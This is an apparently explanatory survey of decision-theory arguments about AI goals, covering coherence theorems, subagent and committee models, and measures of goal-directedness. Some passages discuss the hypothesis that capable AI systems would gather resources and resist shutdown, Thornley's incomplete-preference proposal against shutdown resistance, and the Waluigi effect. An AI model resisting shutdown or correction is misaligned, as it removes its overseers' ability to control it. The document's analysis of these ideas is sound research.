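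Another argument for subagents starts from limited memory. Nobody can hold a complete future state of the world in mind, so a person's preferences must attach to thoughts about some aspect of it. The same future can attract her when she thinks about one aspect and repel her when she thinks about another. If she can plan on the basis of either thought, it is natural to describe the two thoughts as conflicting subagents. If this argument is right, a mind of limited size could not literally rank states of the world.

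Wentworth hypothesised that human behaviour approximates a committee's choices in most situations. He also bet that a complete map of a brain's connections would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one. The bet is about mechanism, and nothing in the mathematics supports it. A commenter made this complaint, saying that subagent theories of the mind are supposed to be about more than gaps in people's preferences.

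One argument is that evolution should favour real subagents. If a mutation changes one member of a committee of subagents, the result is still a committee, and it still avoids spending resources only to end up where it started. A system that avoids such cycles in some other way would probably lose this ability after a random change. Others have suggested that evolution might separate the machinery for finding food from the machinery for hiding from predators, so that a harmful mutation in one would not damage the other. An animal that must react before it knows how fast a predator is might also do best to prepare to fight and to flee at the same time. These are conjectures, and each would need evidence from actual brains or trained networks.

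It is doubtful that the subagents in a real mind must agree unanimously. A reader of Wentworth's essay thought that groups of subagents in a real person would fight for control, with the larger group winning. The reply was that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree. This fits the experience of procrastination better, but the simple committee model does not identify which subagents are strong enough in each case, so a theorist must find that out separately. The "parts" might also be passive, such as different sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn.

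### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has proposed that agents in general consist of cooperating and competing subagents. In *Coalitional agency*, he treats an agent's goals as subagents that are aware of their situation and try to preserve themselves. These subagents bargain with a drive to make the agent's goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect their bargaining positions but don't determine the outcome.

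Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get her soul into heaven, and who then learns that souls don't exist. This is an ontological crisis of the kind de Blanc described. She could abandon the goal, replace it with something like avoiding torture in life, or keep acting on ever stranger hypotheses in which heaven exists. In his account, the result depends on how much influence the old goal has gained. Even a crude goal can keep its influence as the agent becomes more intelligent, much as childhood ambitions still affect adults. A coalition's later goals should therefore depend heavily on its earlier ones.

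Ngo admits that all this is speculative. Researchers still dispute whether whole AI systems are aware of their situation, and assuming that their parts are aware goes a step further. Training may change an AI's goals regardless of any bargain its parts have made, although Ngo thinks advanced systems could influence their own training. Bargains also need enforcement, and Ngo hopes that an agent would keep its earlier promises because it wants its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

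In later work Ngo argued that a coalition should not have to behave like a single expected-utility maximiser. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under plausible conditions, a group that maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose two members each want as much cake as possible and value each additional cake as much as the last. The weighted sum is then either highest when one of them gets all the cake, or the same however they share it. The members might prefer a fair procedure, such as letting one cut and the other choose.

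A critic answered that such members should be content to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since each would expect more on average. Ngo replied that each member would then have a reason to lie about the cost of supplying its cake, and that a member who learned it would get none would have a reason to break the deal. He thinks a coalition needs procedures that reward honesty, and suggests prediction markets for its beliefs, auctions for its actions and votes for its values.

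Another critic pointed out that a chess program can search moves and score positions without any subagents. Even where subagents exist, they may be irrelevant to prediction. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small, specialised organisms, but they cooperate so closely that a casual observer takes it for a single jellyfish. Ngo accepts that very simple subagents, such as one that picks up a cup within the next second, can be ordinary utility maximisers. He defends coalitions for agents that have to form new concepts. When one part of such an agent produces an elaborate plan, another part may have good reason, from experience, to expect it to fail, even if it can't criticise the plan in the plan's own terms. Giving the second part a veto lets the agent use that experience without first translating everything into one model. This is a reason to build agents with several parts, but it does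 not show that each part must have its own preferences.

### Subagents in a neural network

*Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory in which an agent and its subagents are the same kind of object. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet this condition by treating every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome's utility to the agent is the logarithm of its probability, so the agent favours more probable outcomes. They chose this utility because developers train language models to give high log-probability to their training text.

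To combine agents, one raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight and multiplies the results:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 as well. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Suppose the robot can take the long aisle, take the shortcut or wait. Two equally weighted subagents both give the long aisle a probability of 90%. The first gives the shortcut 8% and waiting 2%, and the second does the reverse. Together they give the long aisle about 91.8% and the other options about 4.1% each. This raises each subagent's expected utility from −0.375 to −0.360. Averaging their probabilities would instead lower it to −0.417.

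Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some subagents without harming others. Their own method has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes. If two subagents favour different outcomes, the combination lies between them, and both lose. If they favour the same outcome to different degrees, the one that favours it more strongly loses. Even with more outcomes, some sets of subagents cannot all benefit, whatever weights are used.

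They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any chosen number of different subagents, if the subagents need not benefit. An observer can therefore always describe a network as several subagents, so the description alone is not evidence about the network's structure. Such a description is harder to find if every subagent must benefit, but a subagent that benefits may itself split into parts that do not.

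Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, a reported tendency for a language model trained to have a good trait to become easier to prompt into the opposite one. If training gives more weight to a helpful subagent while the network's overall behaviour barely changes, either other subagents that pull in the same direction must lose weight or subagents that pull the other way must gain it. This result depends on overall behaviour staying nearly the same, which is plausible when developers penalise large departures from the original model but less so when they want a large change. Lee and colleagues add that the subagents in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona inside a trained network.

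## Whether a claim about preferences can be tested when any behaviour maximises some utility

Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximises some utility function. If that were enough for the agent to have preferences, nothing it did could show that it lacked them, and knowing that it had them would not help predict what it would do next.

### A utility function for every policy

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for such functions in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy π, and write π(h) for the action it selects after history h. The utility of taking action a after h is then

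U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step. An agent that departs from π collects less, so π maximises the total.

Suppose a fault leaves the warehouse robot twitching its wheels all day, and a utility function gives it 1 point for each step it spends twitching. Over 1,000 steps it scores 1,000, whereas spending 40 of those steps delivering a crate would have reduced its score to 960. The broken robot therefore maximises this utility function perfectly. Nobody can use it as a money pump either, because it responds to every offer by twitching. Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A" and one that looks up its actions in a table of random entries.

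The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. Most of its conditions concern lotteries, and an observer who watches a policy in a world without chance never sees a choice between lotteries. Only transitivity is left to check, and the observer can satisfy it by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it passed up. The theorem is more useful to someone who already has probabilities and a consistent ranking and wants to know how to act on them.

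Shah was attacking the argument that a superintelligent agent will satisfy the theorem's conditions, so we can model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and therefore it will gather resources and resist shutdown. The conclusion doesn't follow, because we can model the twitching robot in the same way and it does neither. The robot could even be intelligent, if it contained an accurate model of the world that had no influence on its wheels. So we can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it has goals.

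Capable AI systems may still have goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot on purpose. He also expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Elsewhere he argues that developers will probably build goal-directed systems by default, since people can easily phrase what they want from AI as goals. But these claims need evidence about people and training methods.

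The recipe also affects the common worry that maximising a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function gives every history either 1 or 0, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. Maximising this slightly wrong function would result only in a stubbed toe. The worry applies to functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care about their experiences being real, and those functions already describe goals in the ordinary sense.

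### Restricting preferences to states

Shah's utility function refers to actions and histories, so one might try to rule it out by allowing only preferences over states. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines this restriction using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she ranks states and could have stayed where she was, but if she ranks histories, she may enjoy round trips.

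Ngo's state-based definition gives each state a fixed value and counts behaviour as coherent if the agent always picks the action with the highest expected total value over all the states that follow. He knew of no coherence theorem that requires preferences to take this form, and he thought requiring it excluded reasonable goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single moment at which the state of the world shows whether she succeeded, because records of earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

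Restricting preferences further, to end states, does exclude some behaviour. Suppose the end state consists of the robot's position and battery charge when its shift ends. On Monday, with ten minutes left, it is at its dock and fully charged. It could stay there, but it drives a lap of the building and returns with 85% charge. On Tuesday, with ten minutes left, it is at the dock with 85% charge. It could do nothing, but it plugs itself in and finishes fully charged.

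Monday's choice fits an end-state ranking only if 85% is at least as good as a full charge, and Tuesday's only if a full charge is at least as good as 85%. The robot must then be indifferent between the two, but indifference would fit the opposite choices equally well, so no end-state preference explains what it did. A ranking of histories does, since the robot may like both driving laps and finishing with a full battery. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about end states has content because preferences over end states can't explain every behaviour.

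An end-state ranking fits both days if the end state includes the robot's odometer reading. Monday's lap leaves a higher reading, so the robot may have used charge to raise it. This explanation is still testable. An engineer could lift the robot off the floor and give it the chance to spin its wheels, which would satisfy a robot that prefers higher odometer readings but not one that likes laps.

The claim cannot be tested if the observer may add any record at all to the description of a state. Ngo notes that his traveller never returns to quite the same state. She is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If every such difference can matter, no two choices are ever between the same outcomes, and no series of choices can show that she is inconsistent. In everyday life people ignore small differences. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems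 inconsistent, although only accepting the second offer leads to having an ice cream and remembering a refusal. But the coherence arguments allow an agent to care enormously about that memory.

Ngo concluded that the claim "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" is substantial only relative to the features of outcomes that people consider important. He preferred the term "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in the general point.

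### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what we should expect. An argument can give us reason to think twitching robots are less likely without showing that they are impossible. And whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

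In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that justified the upgrade. If the program contains preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for the user's money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is so even if an observer could defend its choices by saying that it enjoys talking to sales software.

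Grace describes two parked cars, with a couple in each, to show that inner preferences can differ while behaviour is the same. One couple is enjoying the view. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

An AI system can come under pressure to become more coherent in three ways: it may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may displace it. Grace expects the corrected system to resemble the original. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it has been making. Grace also expects it to pursue its aims more forcefully, much as a company does when it stops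 appointing chief executives who reverse their predecessors' policies.

She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. A commenter added that an agent might use a simple trick to protect itself from one money pump without changing its other preferences. The pressure may not apply at all to a system that has no preferences, only behavioural tendencies.

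In the discussion beneath Grace's essay, Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different claim. He agrees that coherence arguments apply to an agent if we assume it cares about fairly simple things, but that assumes goal-directedness from the start. Grace responded by distinguishing agents that weakly have goals, because outcomes play some part in their decisions, from agents that strongly have them, because they pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. The two then largely agreed that coherence can push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, by an unknown amount, but that a separate argument is needed to show that an intelligent system will have even weak goals. Shah thinks a superintelligent system would have them, though he found it questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Part of the disagreement was over the word "imply". Another commenter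 pointed out that it often means "make likely" in ordinary speech and suggested "entail", which is now in Shah's title.

Ngo replied that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but what she counts as a preference is a tendency to favour certain outcomes in many circumstances, which is again behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with health, but real people do not have them.

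A commenter answered that a theorem showing doctors how to assign health points when deciding whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, if it worked in practice, but said that the same numbers would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver. His distinction closely matches the one between the predictive and mechanistic readings. A utility function might predict an AI system's choices and still be a poor guide to how the system works or how to design one. Grace's example of the two cars shows that inner conflict can be real, but we already know what her passengers want, whereas we would have to find that out for an AI system.

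### Which outcomes count as different

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The repair that made Maurice's holiday choices consistent can make anyone's choices consistent. If we label every outcome with the option turned down, no outcome appears in two different choices, so the choices cannot form a cycle. John Broome argues that transitivity rules out no pattern of choices until we say which outcomes count as different.

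Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines attempts to rescue the requirements of rationality by dividing outcomes more finely, and takes this warning from Broome. One reply, in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, is that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent. That is a fair defence of the theory, but someone still has to supply the description. We can often ask a person what matters to her. The description for the warehouse robot has to come from its designers' intentions, an inspection of its workings or a guess that later behaviour could refute.

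Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this restriction, transitivity rules out some patterns of preference as irrational. The restriction is less useful for predicting behaviour, because a robot may respond to differences that no rational agent would care about.

### Restating moral rules as goals

Moral philosophers use the same freedom deliberately. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. To "consequentialise" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. James Dreier's recipe, quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as important among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

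This works because the outcome of an act can include everything that would be true if someone performed it, even the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the theory that people must keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The restated theory ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she doesn't. It forbids the same acts, but lying is now wrong because of its outcome rather than because God forbids it. Two theories can therefore give the same verdicts for different reasons, just as a utility function can match a robot's behaviour without describing its mechanism.

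Some rules need a more elaborate ranking. Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises seem worse than one. Philosophers such as Douglas Portmore handle such cases by giving each agent a separate ranking. Abe's ranking places breaking his own promise below Bert and Carl breaking theirs, but a bystander's ranking need not do so.

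Absolute rules cause a different difficulty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a way to restate a total ban on lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. A 1% chance of lying is then exactly as bad as a 99% chance. Dreier instead suggests comparing outcomes first by whether the agent breaks the rule, and using everything else only to settle ties. That produces a sensible ranking, but it violates the continuity condition. If an agent prefers honesty with a lot of money to honesty with little money, and prefers both to lying, no lottery between honesty with a lot of money and lying is exactly as good as honesty with little money, because any chance of lying makes the lottery worse. An agent with an absolute rule can therefore rank outcomes without having a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

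Brown argues that the programme has limits even if consequentialists may define "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. That definition does not guarantee that any such thing exists. Chemists once defined phlogiston as whatever burning bodies release, then found that burning releases nothing of the kind, and there may likewise be no ranking that fits a given moral theory. Showing that every right act maximises something is also not enough, because all acts, right or wrong, maximise the number of integers.

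Brown shows that consequentialism, so defined, requires agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and that each condition rules out some familiar moral theories. For example, a theory that gives Abe and the bystander different rankings is not agent-neutral, and a theory on which every available act can be wrong allows dilemmas. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further, claiming that the strategy fails even for Kantian and Aristotelian ethics.

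These limits are less helpful to someone studying a single robot. She can use a ranking that applies only to that robot, and she needs to explain just what it does. The robot always does something, even when every option is wrong. One fixed ranking must still fit all of its choices, but that constraint disappears too if she can split one outcome into several after seeing each choice.

### Counting a goal only if it predicts

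One response is to measure how much a particular utility function helps to predict an agent's behaviour, rather than ask whether some utility function fits it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

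The observer first chooses a utility function U. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, she finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. This gives her a set of model policies, Π, for agents pursuing U with every degree of skill. She picks the one that best predicts the actual policy π and compares its predictions with random guessing:

MEG(π) = max over π′ in Π of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

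The sum runs over the agent's decisions. For each decision, s is the information the agent has, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options. E averages over what happens when the agent follows π.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. For a single decision, the model policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures skill. The best predictor also gives the cheese 80%, which makes β equal to log 2. With natural logarithms, its average score is

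0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess between two options scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random gets 0. A mouse that heads for the cheese only 20% of the time also gets 0.19, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to happen by accident than consistent pursuit. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG, since halving β compensates.

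An observer who doesn't know the utility function can choose some variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. MacDermott and colleagues computed this score, and the score for a known utility function, in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they added more random moves to the agent's behaviour.

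### What the observer still has to choose

The twitching robot's MEG depends on which variables the observer chooses. Suppose it twitches in a fixed pattern for ten steps, with two possible movements at each. If the observer tests whether it is pursuing some position for the crate, its MEG is zero, because twitching does not affect the crate. If she tests whether it is pursuing its own movements, Shah's utility function predicts every movement, and the MEG is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, the highest possible. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by letting the observer leave the agent's actions out of the variables. They accept that this is her choice, and that she will underestimate the goal-directedness of an agent whose real target she did not think to measure. A score is therefore evidence only about goals involving the chosen variables, and a low score does not show that the agent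 has no goals.

Another of their results concerns end states. Suppose the robot's decisions affect the crate's final position only through the crate's position at noon. Then the robot's MEG with respect to the noon position is at least as high as its MEG with respect to the final position. An agent that wants a result has to bring about the steps towards it, and in such cases the measure cannot distinguish wanting the result from wanting the steps. A robot that cares only about where the crate is at noon can still have a high score for the crate's final position.

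A similar ambiguity arose in the grid world. When the researchers enlarged the goal region, an agent that behaved optimally scored lower with respect to the true goal, because the region was easier to reach and reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. Its score stayed high when the utility function was left unspecified. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its behaviour better.

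Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from several problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or merely not to be hungry, and whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a margin. They also imagine a maze with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

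The empty maze seems the least troubling of these cases. It provides no evidence either way, so a MEG of zero is reasonable. It is harder to tell exactly what the mouse wants, and this problem affects any measure based on behaviour. The result depends on the observer's choices, but it is not arbitrary. Once she has named the variables, the score follows from the agent's behaviour, and another observer can check it or show that different variables predict better.

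An observer can learn more about an agent's goal by intervening than by only watching. MEG describes behaviour in the situations an agent meets, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those situations might distinguish a true goal from one that merely accompanies it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see everything, maximise its utility perfectly and keep the same goal in every new environment, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. Real agents also act on mistaken beliefs. If the robot's map wrongly shows a charger on the far side of the building, Monday's lap may have been a failed attempt to keep its battery full.

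## Objections to subagents: whether their conflicting preferences merge into one

A committee whose members can each veto a loss is safe from money pumps, but it may turn down gains that every member would welcome. Members who noticed this would have a reason to make a deal, which might leave them acting like a single agent with one ranking. Wentworth, who proposed the committee model, came to accept this objection.

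### Soares's traders

Soares raised the objection in a conversation that grew out of a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky. Wentworth had distinguished two standards of efficiency. A system meets the weaker one if nobody can pump resources out of it, and the stronger one if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. He thought that competition pushes systems towards only the weaker standard, and that groups of agents generally fail the stronger one.

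In his example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms with outsiders. One outsider offers Bob two mushrooms in exchange for one of Alice's peppers. Another offers Alice three peppers in exchange for two of Bob's mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade because she would lose a pepper, and Bob vetoes the second because he would lose mushrooms. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would lose nothing. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both, and that Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

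Wentworth pointed out that this requires a way to trade on the side. Soares thought that people who value resources would fight to set one up, and that they could sometimes do without it. For example, suppose Alice and Bob know that an outsider will offer one of two deals with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If each vetoes any deal that would lose them money, they will refuse whichever one is offered. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each expects to gain about $500,000, provided the one who loses a dollar keeps the agreement.

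Soares also answered the point that a market's choices depend on who owns what. He would give the merged agent preferences over how goods are allocated among traders, not over total holdings, so that nothing relevant stays hidden. The traders still need a way to decide how much each trader's gains count, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Soares suggested relying on what each trader considers fair.

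He granted that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. A pancreas and a thalamus, for instance, do not make side deals over the body's energy supply. Wentworth still expected the weaker standard to describe most people better. Soares's argument therefore concerns what rational agents would do, and it predicts how real agents behave only if they can find and keep such deals.

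### A contract over pizza toppings

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell develop the argument and retract Wentworth's earlier view. They imagine that the two of them, David and John, have to share a pizza:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive a few offers to trade their current pizza for another, picked at random. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both would trade mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

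Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract to give up their vetoes. Their joint ranking would then be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Whether David should sign depends on how often each exchange is offered.

Suppose they will receive two offers, and each is mushroom with probability 0.2, anchovy with probability 0.2 and pepperoni with probability 0.6. They accept the first offer, since they prefer all three toppings to cheese. If they keep their vetoes, the only exchange they can make after that is mushroom for pepperoni. They end with mushroom with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, anchovy with probability 0.2 and pepperoni with probability 0.72.

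If both give up their vetoes, they exchange mushroom for anchovy with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and anchovy for pepperoni with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. David now loses his anchovy three times as often as he gains it, so the contract makes him worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to let chance decide, when the two sign, whether each veto goes. If John's veto goes for certain and David's with probability 1/3, both exchanges happen with probability 0.04, and anchovy stays as likely as before:

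| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 8% | 20% | 72% | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Both give them up | 4% | 12% | 84% | 2.08 | 2.72 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 4% | 20% | 76% | 2.16 | 2.56 |

The random contract shifts four percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Whatever the result of the draw, it leaves them with a joint utility function. If David keeps his veto, the pair has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni but ranks both above mushroom, so a function that gives anchovy and pepperoni the same value can describe their preferences.

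### The general claim and its difficulties

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern. So do the warehouse robot's noisy route, the same route made two seconds faster, and the silent route. In every such case, they argue, the agent can add a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another, and choose the probabilities so that C comes up as often as before while some probability moves from A to B.

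If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function fits them. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and has no preference between y and z. It must then have a preference between x and z, or else its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer z to x, because by transitivity it would then prefer z to y. So it prefers x to z. Two options between which the agent has no preference therefore compare the same way with every other option, and a utility function can give them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to keep filling in its ranking until a utility function fits.

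They list several difficulties. If outsiders offer specific exchanges, such as sausage for mushroom, David and John can benefit from accepting a mushroom pizza neither wants in order to trade it later. The argument then has to use each topping's value for later trades, which falls as time runs out and changes with news about who is trading. The contract would therefore have to set out a policy rather than a fixed ranking. David and John are also oddly short-sighted while they trade, though they look ahead when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance and the agent merely acts on them. The argument also assumes that both expect the same offers.

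Wentworth and Lorell see a practical test in financial markets. Most economists hold that real markets have no representative agent. If so, someone should be able to arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains.

Even if the subagents' preferences merged completely, that would not show that the resulting agent ranks end states. Its utility function could still be defined over whole histories, as *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out. Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023) that working out what goals an AI is likely to develop is sometimes more important than formally modelling how it decides.

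### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown relies on incomplete preferences. He replied that Wentworth and Lorell had refuted only one way of acting on such preferences, in which the agent looks one step ahead and refuses any trade that one of its subagents dislikes. He had already noted in *There are no coherence theorems* that this rule can leave an agent with less than it could have had.

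Thornley's own rule applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available one leads to a result that is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The agent therefore never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down or knows it can reach later.

The rules lead to different pizzas when David and John know which exchanges are coming:

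| Rule | They hold mushroom and can exchange it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni | They hold pepperoni and can exchange it for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Choose arbitrarily whenever there is no preference | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom |
| Veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Thornley's rule | Anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni or anchovy |

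In the middle column, John's veto leaves the pair with mushroom, though both would rather have pepperoni. Under Thornley's rule, they see that they can get pepperoni, so they rule out mushroom and accept the anchovy. In the right-hand column, they may trade pepperoni for anchovy, but they won't then trade anchovy for mushroom, because they have already turned down pepperoni. In both cases they avoid the loss and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

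Thornley argues that if the agent can't foresee the later exchange, missing it is like not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent doesn't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, likewise requires the victim of a money pump to know in advance what decision problem it faces. But a training process can penalise losses that the agent never notices. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences, but he denies that this vindicates the usual coherence argument, in which the agent itself notices the waste and changes its preferences.

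Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley's rule extends to this case if the agent treats each choice as a lottery. Suppose David and John hold mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, which they will later be able to trade for pepperoni with probability q. John's utility is 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. If they plan to take the pepperoni when they can, John's expected utility is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from accepting the anchovy and 2 from keeping the mushroom. David always expects more from accepting. If q is above 1/2, both prefer to accept and need no contract. If q is below 1/2, John expects more from keeping the mushroom, so keeping it is not a mistake by the pair's own preferences.

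A critic objected that accepting would still never turn out worse. It leads either to pepperoni, which the pair prefers to mushroom, or to anchovy, which it doesn't rank against mushroom. Thornley replied that this way of comparing lotteries goes round in a circle. Take a robot that has no preference between noisy and silent routes, even if one of them becomes slightly faster or slower:

- It should prefer the silent route to a coin toss between a slower silent route and a faster noisy one.
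- It should prefer that toss to the noisy route.
- It should prefer the noisy route to a toss between a slower noisy route and a faster silent one.
- It should prefer that toss to the silent route, where the circle began.

At each step, the preferred choice is better on one side of the coin and unranked on the other.

Philosophers have since examined how agents with incomplete preferences should choose when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a coin decides which of two doors leads to the noisy route and which to the silent one, and whichever route is behind the left door becomes two seconds faster. However the coin lands, the robot has no preference between the resulting routes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality still requires it to choose the left door, which offers the same chance of each route, but two seconds faster. The robot can meet this requirement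 without completing its preferences, because both members of its committee expect a better outcome from the left door.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens study the usual evidence for preference gaps in *Small amendment arguments* (2025), which is that slightly improving one option fails to settle a choice. They conclude that such cases need not make rational choice impossible. Another philosopher accepts that an agent with gaps may knowingly make a series of choices that leads to a worse result than it could have had, but denies that this makes the agent less rational. This goes further than Thornley, whose rule is meant to prevent such results.

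### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that incomplete preferences need not lead to waste. He calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He assumes only that its preferences contain no circle of options, each at least as good as the one before, with a strict preference somewhere in it. Bradley argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rationality requires no more than this, so preferences need not even be transitive.

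Petersen's choice rule builds on one of Bradley's. The agent first discards every plan it ranks below another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From the plans that remain, it may pick any that was not, at an earlier point, worse than another plan in this group. The agent never has to choose against a preference, and it uses the past only to break ties, as when a pair that has swapped pepperoni for anchovy then refuses to switch to mushroom.

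He models the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with finitely many plans, and he assumes precise probabilities and stable preferences. Under these assumptions, an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step is invulnerable as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent will do afterwards. That condition can fail if someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. An agent that works backwards from the end of the tree is invulnerable even then. The size of the tree makes no difference, which answers Wentworth's complaint that examples with two or three choices are too simple.

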